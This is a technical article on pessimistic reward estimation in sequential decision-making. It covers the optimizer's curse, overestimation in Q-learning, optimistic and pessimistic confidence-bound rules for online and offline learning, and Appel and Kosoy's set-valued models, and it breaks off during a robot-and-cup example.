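# Pessimistic reward estimates and the pessimistic bettor in sequential decision-making

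## Why estimates of unknown rewards run too high

Pessimistic reward estimation is a family of methods for agents that must act repeatedly in an unknown environment. Such an agent estimates what each action will earn and tends to take the one with the highest estimate, so an estimate that is too high can mislead it for a long time. Pessimistic methods lower the estimates, or rank actions by the worst result consistent with what the agent knows. The subject draws on statistics, decision theory and reinforcement learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proposes a scheme that estimates rewards by running an imaginary betting market, in which one bettor gains wealth whenever a reward falls short of the estimate.

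### Agents, rewards and regret

In each round the agent picks an action, observes an outcome, and computes a reward between 0 and 1 from the two. The agent may be a household robot working around people, a self-driving car, or a program that manages a share portfolio while other traders try to profit from its habits; all three examples come from Appel and Kosoy. The simplest version is called the bandit problem, after slot machines, and its actions are called arms. The agent sees only the result of the arm it pulls, so if it pulls arm 3, it does not find out what reward arm 7 would have given.

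A model is a hypothesis about what outcomes each action can produce. An estimate is the agent's figure for an action's expected reward, which is the average reward the action would earn over many repetitions.

Researchers judge an agent by its regret, which is the reward that some standard of comparison would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.8 and the agent collects 700 over 1,000 rounds, its regret against always pulling the best arm is 100. Appel and Kosoy instead use the highest expected reward that a correct model guarantees as their standard. Under any standard, the usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, for instance, it might be 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the regret per round keeps shrinking.

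The same setting covers tasks that take several steps before anyone can say how well they went. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in every situation that may arise. If the agent chooses a policy at the start of an episode and then follows it, the policy is the action and the whole sequence of events in the episode is the outcome. Game theorists call this the normal form of a sequential problem, as Sunehag and Hutter (2015) note in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. Treating each policy as an arm makes the list of arms very long. With two possible actions in each of 20 situations, the agent has more than a million policies to choose from.

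### The optimizer's curse

Long lists of arms matter because of a statistical effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. For example, an agent might have ten arms that each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, so each arm's true value is 0.5. The agent pulls each arm 25 times and uses the average payout as its estimate. The errors are independent and approximately normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the agent repeated this many times, the estimate for any given arm would average 0.5.

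The agent picks the arm with the highest estimate. That estimate exceeds 0.5 unless all ten estimates are 0.5 or lower, which happens about once in a thousand tries if the errors are normal. The highest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, according to the table of Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. The highest estimate therefore averages 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.1, or about 0.65, while the agent receives only 0.5 per round on average.

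With two arms, the highest estimate would average about 0.56, and with four, about 0.60. Each added arm increases the excess, but by less than the one before.

The effect does not depend on normal errors or on equal arms. Let the pick be the arm with the highest estimate, and the best arm be the one with the highest true value. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best arm's estimate, and the pick's true value is no higher than the best arm's true value. The pick's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best arm. If the estimates are unbiased, the best arm's difference averages zero, so the pick's difference averages zero or more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives the same inequality from the convexity of the maximum function, which implies that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum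 of the averages.

The excess is larger when the arms' true values are closer together. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives whose true values lay a fixed distance apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in their original figures and showed that the excess shrinks much more slowly with distance than they had first reported. With no distance between the alternatives, the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the pick by 0.85 standard deviations on average. At a distance of one standard deviation, the excess is still 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22), although the pick is the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the excess is 0.07. Shared errors also shrink the excess, because an error that raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount does not affect which one is highest.

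In the ten-arm example the agent's regret is zero, since no other arm would have given a higher reward. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the general point that the naive estimate of a decision's value is too high, though the decision itself may be sound. The overestimate does harm when another decision relies on it. For example, an agent might pay 0.6 per round for access to the ten arms, or turn down a safe alternative worth 0.55.

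Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the agent starts from a prior belief about what arms are usually worth and moves each estimate towards it. If true values are normally distributed around 0.5, and both they and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate of 0.65 should move halfway to 0.5, to 0.575. If the prior is correct, this removes the curse. Ben-Haim raises the question of where the prior should come from.

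### How the error compounds in Q-learning

When decisions follow one another, the agent takes a maximum at every step, and each maximum adds its own excess. The clearest case is Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. For every situation s and action a the agent stores a value Q(s, a), its estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

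r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. The agent thus builds one estimate on the highest of several later estimates.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) gave the first account of this overestimation in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose n actions are equally good and the errors in their stored values are spread evenly between −w and +w. With discount factor γ, the target is then too high by γw(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For ten actions, w = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, that is about 0.08. This small excess becomes part of the stored value and carries over into the target for the preceding step, where a new excess is added. If fresh errors of the same size arise at every step, the total excess approaches 0.08/(1 − 0.95), or about 1.6.

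Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal that paid a reward of 1, so no correct value could exceed 1. With one of the less successful methods for storing values, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more. They also calculated how much error learning could tolerate. For a task of 60 steps with five actions, they expected learning to fail, in an unfavourable but plausible case, once w exceeded 0.0094.

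Their errors came from an imperfect method of storing values. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) showed that randomness in the rewards is enough to cause overestimates, even when the agent stores every value exactly in a table. In its roulette example, the agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away, which pays nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to all the actions, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at more than $22. Q-learning provably reaches the correct values in the limit, but 100,000 rounds were far too few here.

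Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two sets of estimates from separate data, using one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. The luck that made an action look best in one set does not carry over to the other, so in the ten-arm example the second set's estimate for the chosen arm averages 0.5, the correct value. When the arms' true values differ, the method tends to underestimate the best arm's value because it sometimes picks a worse arm.

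In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested deep Q-networks, which store the values in a neural network, on 49 Atari video games and found that the values were too high in all of them. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. In Pong, the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate. Overestimates do harm when they raise some actions above better ones, which cannot happen if all values rise equally. A version that partly separated choosing an action from estimating its value raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level.

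Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, found across 57 games that that version still overestimates, while two fully separate networks mostly underestimate. The separate networks nevertheless scored better overall. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, gives some theoretical support for this asymmetry by deriving separate upper limits for errors above and below the correct values. The limit is tighter for errors below, but underestimates can still be larger than overestimates in individual runs.

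### When an estimate that is too high comes down

An agent that gathers its own data corrects some overestimates by trying the arms it has overestimated. In the ten-arm example, 75 more pulls of the arm estimated at 0.65 would bring its average down to about 0.54. Well before that, the agent would probably have switched to the runner-up, whose estimate is likely to be too high as well and would also fall. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes this as the natural correction in ordinary reinforcement learning. Estimates that are too low are not corrected this way, since an agent that follows the highest estimate may never pull those arms again. Many algorithms therefore use confidence bounds to deliberately raise the estimates of little-tried arms. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this deliberate optimism, which applies where estimates are known to be uncertain,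 from the errors of Q-learning, which arise where estimates appear to be certain.

Self-correction also requires mistakes that the agent can recover from. Sunehag and Hutter recall an example in which one of two actions leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest. The agent has no way to tell which is which before it tries one, and it can't undo its choice afterward.

If the data are fixed, no new observations can correct an overestimate. A program that learns to choose treatments from old hospital records cannot try out the treatment it favours, so an estimate of 0.65 for an arm worth 0.5 stays at 0.65. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this lack of new data as the reason why overestimation is so hard to remove in this setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with fixed data, the maximum in Q-learning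 may also fall on an action that nobody took in that situation, so that its value is pure extrapolation. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) showed that a naive method may need data that are informative about every policy, including the bad ones, to guarantee a nearly optimal choice, because any policy might look good by accident.

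Another difficulty arises when no model fully describes the world. Appel and Kosoy consider this normal for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent. Their models may therefore be set-valued, meaning that they limit an action's possible outcomes without fixing the probabilities. Suppose a correct model of this kind implies only that a certain arm gives a reward of at least 0.7. The arm in fact gives 0.8 every time, and the agent keeps estimating 0.9. The estimate is too high by 0.1 in every round, so after 1,000 pulls the estimates total 100 more than the reward the agent has received. Comparing the estimate with the model will never expose this error, since 0.9 is consistent with a reward of at least 0.7.

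Averaging past rewards would fix that case, but it fails in others because the world's behaviour may change in ways the model allows. Suppose the arm gives a reward of 1 for 500 rounds and 0.7 for the next 500. The running average falls only gradually, so it exceeds the rewards by a total of about 104 over the second 500 rounds. Doubling the length of both stretches doubles this excess. Appel and Kosoy therefore treat disagreement with a correct model and excess over the actual rewards as two separate errors, and their method has to keep both small.

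### What pessimism means

Pessimism in this literature is a rule for computing an estimate or making a choice. Buckman and colleagues state it as a rule for choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world. Suppose the agent knows only that one arm is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 and another between 0.2 and 0.9. The pessimistic agent takes the first arm because it is worth at least 0.5, while the second could be worth as little as 0.2. The agent need not believe that either arm will do its worst. The drawback of the rule is that if the second arm is worth 0.9, the agent may never find out.

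An algorithm can instead apply pessimism to the estimate. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common method that keeps two estimates of each value and computes its training targets from the lower one. When they trained an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same algorithm on two simulated robots, the optimistic version did better on one and the pessimistic version on the other. Appel and Kosoy's pessimistic bettor also acts on the estimate, but its influence rises and falls with its wealth, which grows after rewards below the estimate and shrinks after rewards above it.

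## Optimism and pessimism with gathered data and with fixed data

Whether an agent should raise or lower its uncertain estimates depends largely on whether it can gather more data. Either way, it needs a measure of how uncertain each estimate is, usually a pair of confidence bounds.

### Upper and lower confidence bounds

Suppose an arm pays independent rewards between 0 and 1 that always come from the same distribution, and n pulls have given an average of m. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance is at least 1 − δ that the arm's true mean lies between

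m − √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) and m + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The first number is a lower confidence bound and the second an upper confidence bound. The square root is the margin, and δ is the chance of error the agent chooses to accept. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136 after 100 pulls and 0.068 after 400, so halving it takes four times as many pulls. Kevin Jamieson's university lecture, also titled *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses this inequality throughout. If the bounds of K arms must all hold at once, the agent replaces 2/δ with 2K/δ. For ten arms with 100 pulls each, this widens the margin from 0.136 to 0.173. Other methods, including some based on betting, can give tighter bounds.

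An agent can choose the arm with the highest average (the greedy rule), the highest upper bound (the optimistic rule) or the highest lower bound (the pessimistic rule). *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats all three as one family, in which the agent adds a multiple of 1/√n to each arm's average, where n is the number of times that arm has been pulled. The multiple is zero for the greedy rule, positive for the optimistic rule and negative for the pessimistic rule. The rules can choose different arms only when some arms have been pulled more often than others, because otherwise each rule adds the same amount to every average.

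### Why optimism works for an agent that gathers data

Suppose the agent has pulled arm A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and arm B four times, with an average of 0.75. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 0.64 for A and 1.43 for B. The optimistic agent pulls B because its upper bound is higher, even though that bound is uninformative, since no reward can exceed 1. If B's true mean is 0.5, its average falls towards 0.5 and its margin shrinks, so after about 100 more pulls its upper bound drops below A's. If A's true mean is 0.6, the agent has by then lost about 10 units of reward compared with pulling A. If B's true mean is instead 0.75, the agent keeps pulling B and gains an average of 0.15 per round over A.

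This works for any set of arms whose true means lie within their bounds. The agent picks the arm with the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least as high as the best arm's mean. The chosen arm's mean is at most two margins below its upper bound, so the regret in that round, against always pulling the best arm, is at most twice the chosen arm's margin. Every pull shrinks that margin, so the agent cannot keep making the same large mistake.

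An arm whose mean is Δ below the best gets at most about 2 ln(2K/δ)/Δ² pulls. With two arms, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.2, this is at most about 219 pulls, for a total regret of about 44. Over a long run, the agent has to lower δ for the bounds to hold in every round, and its total regret then grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

An optimistic agent chooses the option with the highest possible return, which is not always the most uncertain option. Sunehag and Hutter give an example in which one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. A method that explores the most uncertain option would try the first, but an optimistic agent would not, because the first option's best case is worse than the second's worst case. If a third option returns between 0.2 and 0.85, the optimistic agent tries it, even though its midpoint of 0.525 is below the second option's 0.75.

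Many optimistic algorithms for tasks with several steps add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, point out that this estimate may be wrong when the agent knows little, and that even small errors can spread through the value estimates and cause needless exploration. Their algorithm takes a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of uncertainty, and shifts the weight towards the reward as the uncertainty falls. They prove that over long runs its regret is close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. The proof needs a weaker form of optimism than earlier proofs usually assumed.

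### How pessimism locks an agent in

Suppose an agent knows from many pulls that one arm gives a reward of 0.5, and has never tried a second arm, which gives 0.7. The first arm's lower bound is close to 0.5, and the second arm's is 0, the lowest possible reward. The pessimistic agent pulls the first arm, learns nothing about the second, and faces the same choice in the next round. Its regret grows by 0.2 every round and reaches 200 after 1,000 rounds. An optimistic agent would try the second arm at once, because that arm's upper bound is 1.

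A pessimistic agent may stay stuck on a worse arm even if it starts with a few samples of the best one. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study agents that start with some old data and then learn from their own choices. They construct a problem in which the best arm has the fewest old samples and every other arm gives a fixed reward. Pulling a fixed-reward arm only raises its lower bound, so a pessimistic agent that does not choose the best arm in the first round never will. In the worst case, the agent's expected regret per round is at least 0.07 or 0.15/√n, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of old samples of the best arm. With 25 samples, the expected regret is at least 0.03 per round for as long as the agent runs.

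Sunehag and Hutter contrast this with passive prediction, where theorists usually combine uncertainty about probabilities with caution. A forecaster sees the same data whatever she predicts, so caution doesn't reduce the information she gets, but an agent that acts has to take risks to produce the experience it learns from.

One suggestion for worlds in which some mistakes are permanent is to combine pessimism with optimism. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster under any of its hypotheses, then chooses optimistically among the rest. This may rule out the best action. In one example, with two untested actions whose results are permanent, the agent would have to rule out both and therefore reconsider both.

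### Exploring for some users and playing safe for others

An agent can also escape lock-in if someone else explores. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a new medical treatment that some volunteers are willing to try, while other patients want only what is well tested. One learner uses the optimistic rule to choose treatments for the volunteers. A second learner chooses for the cautious patients by applying the pessimistic rule to the volunteers' data. They assume that both groups respond to treatment in the same way and that one patient from each group arrives in every round.

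Under certain conditions, the cautious patients' total regret stays below a constant, however many rounds pass. A single learner that serves everyone cannot achieve this, because its regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The volunteers are no worse off than they would be with a good ordinary learner.

Two properties explain the result in the bandit case. First, the pessimistic rule almost never chooses a poor arm once some better arm has enough samples, and the number of samples needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Second, the optimistic learner spends most of its rounds on the best arms, so their samples soon exceed that number. In round k, the chance that either property fails is at most on the order of 1/k^(2α−1), where α is a constant above 1 that widens the margins. The sum of these chances over infinitely many rounds is finite,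 so the expected number of mistakes is finite too.

The main condition is that every arm that is not among the best must be worse by at least some fixed amount, called the gap. In tasks with several steps, the same must hold for the actions in every situation. Huang and colleagues prove that without this condition, splitting the users gives no benefit in the worst case, even if the first learner gives up reward for its own users to collect the best possible data. The gaps in the worst case can be smaller in longer runs, and small gaps are hard for either learner to detect.

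In tasks with several steps, the second learner uses pessimistic value iteration, which other researchers developed for agents that cannot gather new data.

### Choosing from fixed data

Suppose the agent must now choose between arms A and B for good, from the same data as before:

| | Samples | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Arm B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 1 |

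The greedy rule and the optimistic rule pick B, and the pessimistic rule picks A. If each reward is 0 or 1, B succeeded in three of its four pulls. An arm with a true mean of 0.5 does at least that well 31% of the time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls optimism counterproductive in this setting because it favours actions with little data, and the agent cannot learn more by trying them.

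The greedy rule does worse when there are many rarely tried arms. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and supplies most of the data, while each of the other arms gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. If ten of these other arms appear once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gives 1. The greedy agent then picks an arm that did, and loses 0.25 per round on average. More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. For any sample size of 500 or more, there is a problem in which the best arm is expected to supply about 91% of the data, yet the greedy agent's expected regret is close to 0.3 per round.

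The two rules differ in which errors they have to pay for. With a single permanent choice, the regret per round is the best arm's true mean minus the chosen arm's true mean. It is the sum of three differences:

- the best arm's true mean minus its estimate;
- the best arm's estimate minus the chosen arm's estimate;
- the chosen arm's estimate minus its true mean.

The second difference is never positive, because the agent picks the arm with the highest estimate. The first averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, because the data don't affect which arm is best. The third is the optimizer's curse, which arises because the data affect which arm the agent picks. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) divides regret in this way, and calls the first difference intrinsic uncertainty and the third spurious correlation. If the bounds hold, the greedy agent's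 regret is at most the best arm's margin plus the chosen arm's margin.

The pessimistic agent uses lower bounds as its estimates. If the bounds hold, the chosen arm's lower bound is no higher than its true mean, so the third difference cannot be positive either. Only the first difference can be positive, and it is at most twice the best arm's margin. Xiao and colleagues consider this inequality folklore and note that it parallels the argument for optimism. The optimist's regret depends on the margin of the arm it chose, which shrinks with every pull. With fixed data, no margin shrinks, so it is safer to depend on the best arm's margin, provided the data contain enough samples of that arm.

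In the example, the margins are 0.04 for A and 0.68 for B. If A is the better arm, then by this reasoning the pessimist's regret is at most 0.09 per round, while the greedy agent's is at most 0.72. If B is the better arm, the pessimist's bound is twice 0.68, which is more than the range of rewards and so rules nothing out.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with several steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, plans backward from the end of the task. Take a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a data set of past episodes. The value of every situation after the last step is 0. The algorithm then works through the steps from the last to the first, and at each one it does the following:

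1. For every situation and action, it estimates from the data the reward for that action plus the average value of the situation that comes next.
2. It computes a margin for this estimate, which is large if the data contain few cases of that action in that situation.
3. It subtracts the margin. If the result is below 0 it becomes 0, and if it exceeds the most that the remaining steps could pay, it becomes that amount.
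4. In every situation, it picks the action with the highest result and stores that result as the situation's value, for use at the preceding step.

The pessimistic algorithm subtracts a margin from its estimates, while ordinary planning uses no margin and algorithms that explore add the margin instead. In Jamieson's lecture, which assumes known rewards, the margin is H · √(ln(8M/δ) / (2n)), where n is the number of cases in the data and M is the number of combinations of situation, action and step.

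The proof that this works has two parts. Suppose all the margins are large enough to cover the errors. The first part shows that the value the algorithm stores for a situation never exceeds what its policy would really earn from there. This holds after the last step, where both are 0. If it holds at one step, it holds at the step before, because the margin the algorithm subtracts is at least as large as any overestimate. The regret is therefore at most the shortfall, which is the best policy's true value minus the stored value.

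The second part limits the shortfall. The stored value is the highest result in that situation, so it is at least as high as the result for the action the best policy would take. That result can be too low for two reasons. The estimate may be up to one margin too low, and the algorithm has subtracted another. It also builds on the stored values for the next step, which have shortfalls of their own. The shortfall in any situation is therefore at most twice the margin for the best policy's action, plus the average shortfall in the situation that follows. Applying this from the first step to the last gives

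regret ≤ 2 × the sum of the margins along the best policy's path, on average.

For the greedy version, Jamieson derives a limit with a second sum of the same form, over the margins along the greedy policy's path. A greedy policy will steer towards a rarely seen situation if a few lucky cases make it look valuable. The margins there are large, so the second sum may be much larger than the first. The pessimistic policy may also enter situations with large margins, but the algorithm has already subtracted those margins from its values.

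The guarantee can still require a lot of data. For a task with 10 steps, 50 situations and four actions, with δ = 0.05, Jamieson's formula requires about 250,000 cases of every action on the best policy's path to limit regret to 1 out of a possible 10. Halving the permitted regret quadruples that number.

No method can avoid all of this loss. For tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on pessimistic value iteration in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps. They assume little about the data; the episodes must come from the task itself, but the collection method may have changed along the way.

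### Coverage

How good the guarantee is depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues express this as a number, C*. For each action in each situation, they divide how often the best policy would take it by how often it occurs in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. In a bandit problem, C* is simply 1 divided by the best arm's share of the data, so a share of one tenth gives C* = 10. With N samples of K arms, where N is not too small, the chance is at least 1 − 2δ that the pessimist's regret per round is no more than

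2√(C* · ln(2K/δ) / N).

For ten arms, 10,000 samples, C* = 10 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.15.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses the term all-policy coverage for data that are informative about every policy. Naive methods may need such data, but the paper explains that pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. The single policy does not have to be the best one, because a pessimist does at least nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. If hospital records come from competent doctors, for instance, a pessimistic program should be able to learn a policy about as good as theirs, even if the best treatment hardly appears in the records.

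Pessimism is not always best, even with good coverage. If the best arm's expected share of the data is more than half, the agent can choose the arm that appears most often. With an expected share of two thirds and 200 samples, this rule picks the wrong arm in fewer than one in 100,000 cases. Its expected regret falls exponentially as the data grow, while the pessimist's guarantee improves only as 1/√N. If the best arm's expected share is below half, the rule may fail completely.

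Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule behaves like the greedy rule when its margin is almost zero, and picks the arm that appears most often in the data when its margin is very large. No single margin is optimal both when the best arm makes up more than half of the data and when it makes up less. But if the agent has to choose in at least two different situations, the pessimistic rule is optimal at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors.

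### The minimax objection

All these guarantees for pessimism assume that the data cover a good policy. Xiao and colleagues drop that assumption and compare rules by their worst case over all bandit problems with a given number of samples from each arm. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule improves on its worst case by more than a constant factor. Up to a logarithmic factor, the greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal, with worst-case regret of order 1/√n, where n is the number of samples from the least-sampled arm.

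Each rule has its own worst case. The pessimist is likely to miss the least-sampled arm when it is the best one, and the optimist is likely to pick that arm when it is slightly worse than the others. The greedy rule can make either mistake.

A stricter test is whether a rule does nearly as well on every problem as the best minimax optimal rule for that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule passes this test with fixed data. With two arms, a rule that favours the first arm can have far lower regret than a neutral rule when the first arm is better, and the same holds for the second arm. No rule can favour both arms, and any given rule's disadvantage on its unfavourable problems grows without limit as the data grow. They conclude that their results challenge earlier claims that pessimism is optimal.

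Which rule does better depends on which arms were sampled. If the people who collected the data sampled a good arm heavily and neglected some bad ones, the pessimist picks the good arm and the optimist picks a neglected one. The optimist does better if they sampled only bad arms, but this is less common when the arms are chosen at random. With ten arms, five of them sampled heavily, there are 252 possible selections. Xiao and colleagues derive an upper bound on each rule's regret, and the pessimist's bound is lower in at least 251 of these selections. The possible exception is the selection of the five worst arms. With two arms, each rule has the lower bound half the time. In simulations with random selections, the share of problems on which the pessimist did best of the three rules quickly approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

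Xiao and colleagues also offer a criterion that divides a rule's regret on each problem by the error a good estimator would make in predicting the best arm's value. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by any amount. The criterion favors the pessimistic rule because uncertainty about the best arm limits that rule's regret. Xiao and colleagues present the criterion only as a characterization of pessimism, and pessimism helps when the data are informative about the best arm's value.

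Sentenac and colleagues point out that these results do not contradict those of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who fix the best arm's coverage first and then look for the worst case, whereas Xiao and colleagues allow worst cases in which the best arm has hardly any data. So the disagreement is mostly about where the data come from. Sales records from an experienced trader probably include some good decisions, which favours the pessimist, but records from a failed strategy may not. If the data cover every action well, the choice of rule matters less. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites an observation that diverse data may reduce the need for pessimism. This agrees with the simple case of equal sample counts, where all three rules pick the same arm.

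### Average regret and missing actions

Pessimism also loses its advantage if the standard is average regret under a prior belief, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves. Each arm has a posterior mean, which is its expected reward given the prior and the data. Picking the arm with the highest posterior mean gives the highest expected reward for every possible data set, so no other rule, including a pessimistic one, can do better on average.

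This greedy rule uses posterior means rather than raw averages, so it already allows for small samples, but its choice may depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the rewards of arms A and B are all 1 or 0. If the agent initially considers every true mean equally likely, the posterior means are 0.60 for A and 0.67 for B, and it picks B. If its prior for each arm carries as much weight as ten earlier pulls, half of them successful, B's posterior mean is 0.57 and the agent picks A. The proof applies to each agent under its own prior, and a badly wrong prior can lead to a bad choice. The pessimistic rule needs no prior, although the agent still has to choose δ.

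Another difficulty arises if the best action is missing from the data. *A Tale of Two Cities* (Bian, Qi and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller who sets prices from old sales records that may not include the best price. Standard pessimism would overlook that price. Because demand falls as the price rises, the paper's method can limit the range of what an untried price could earn. For example, suppose the seller is known to sell 100 units at a price of 10 and 60 units at a price of 20. At a price of 16, sales would lie between 60 and 100 units and revenue between 960 and 1,600. A pessimist charges 20, which brings in 1,200.

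Bian and colleagues compare this with a rule they call opportunism, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. A firm that charges 20 could miss out on 400, if a price of 16 would have brought in 1,600. A firm that charges 16 could miss out on at most 240, so the opportunist charges 16. The pessimist looks instead at the lowest revenue each price could bring in. Bian and colleagues suggest that pessimism suits small firms that one bad outcome could bankrupt, and opportunism suits firms that can bear more risk. For both rules they prove an upper limit on regret with two parts, one for errors in estimating demand and one for the possibility that the best price is missing from the data. The second part is zero if the data include the best price.

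### When old data are only the beginning

Many agents start with old data and then continue to learn, so they fall between the two settings. Sentenac and colleagues show that the better rule then depends on how long the agent will run. Suppose there are ten arms and 10,000 old samples. Nine of the arms have four samples each, and the tenth has all the rest. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their formulas give roughly the following worst-case regret against always pulling the best arm:

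| Rounds after the old data | Optimistic rule | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,100 | 500,000 |

By this standard, pessimism has no advantage even in a single round, which is the minimax result again. It does have an advantage when measured against the average reward of whoever collected the data. A company replacing an existing policy may care more about this second standard, since it does not want the new policy to do worse than the old one. In a single round, the optimist's worst-case regret by the second standard is still about 0.5, while the pessimist's is about 0.01. The optimist tends to try one of the nine poorly known arms, and with no later rounds it cannot use what it learns.

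Their own algorithm combines the two rules using a budget. It first sets a benchmark slightly below the lower bound of the pessimist's first choice. Each pessimistic choice is expected to earn a little more than the benchmark, and the algorithm adds this surplus to the budget. It makes the optimistic choice only if the budget would stay positive even if that arm were worth no more than its lower bound. The budget also includes the surplus that could still be earned in the remaining rounds, so the algorithm can explore sooner in a long run.

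One parameter controls how freely the algorithm explores. At zero, the algorithm always makes the pessimistic choice, and at high values it behaves much like the optimistic rule. In experiments, Sentenac and colleagues got the best results with values between 0.1 and 1. They prove that the algorithm does nearly as well as the better of the two rules, whether it is compared with the best arm or with the policy that produced the data. The number of rounds doesn't have to be set in advance, because the algorithm can start by planning for two rounds and double that number each time it runs out.

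## Models that leave part of the world open

The confidence bounds in the last section hold because every pull of an arm draws its reward from the same distribution. A household robot can learn how often a cup slips from its gripper, but it can't assume a fixed distribution for the behavior of the people around it, who change their habits and react to what it does.

### Why an agent may have no exact model

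Theorists call a learning problem realizable if one of the agent's models describes the environment exactly. An agent that gives this model any initial probability above zero and updates by Bayes' rule will eventually make predictions that closely match what happens. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes realizability, as Kosoy said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She objects that an agent can't model the world exactly, because the world contains the agent and the agent can only work with models simpler than itself. It can't even have a perfect model of itself, since it might look up the model's prediction and do the opposite.

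*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's work, uses a coin to show what can go wrong. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, and initially considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, the best approximation the agent's models allow. But suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, although every flip in the next run will land on the other side. The agent takes about a third of that run to favour the correct side. Because the runs keep doubling in length, the predictions never settle.

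An agent could keep an exact model and accept extra regret in proportion to the model's error. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a model that is about equally accurate everywhere, while realistic approximations often fail in particular regions. A robot's model might work well in an empty hall but be useless in a busy kitchen. Another common approach in robust planning is to train the agent in a simulator and allow for a margin of error around the simulator's probabilities. That requires a fairly accurate simulator, and there may be no such simulator of people.

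### What a set-valued model leaves out

Suppose the robot has to bring a cup to the dining table and earns nothing if it drops the cup. It can go through an empty hall or through the kitchen, where someone is cooking. In the hall, it drops the cup on 20% of trips. On the rest, it earns 0.75, because the hall is the longer way. In the kitchen, it drops the cup on 10% of trips. On the rest, it earns 1 if the cook steps aside and 0.5 if the cook blocks the way.

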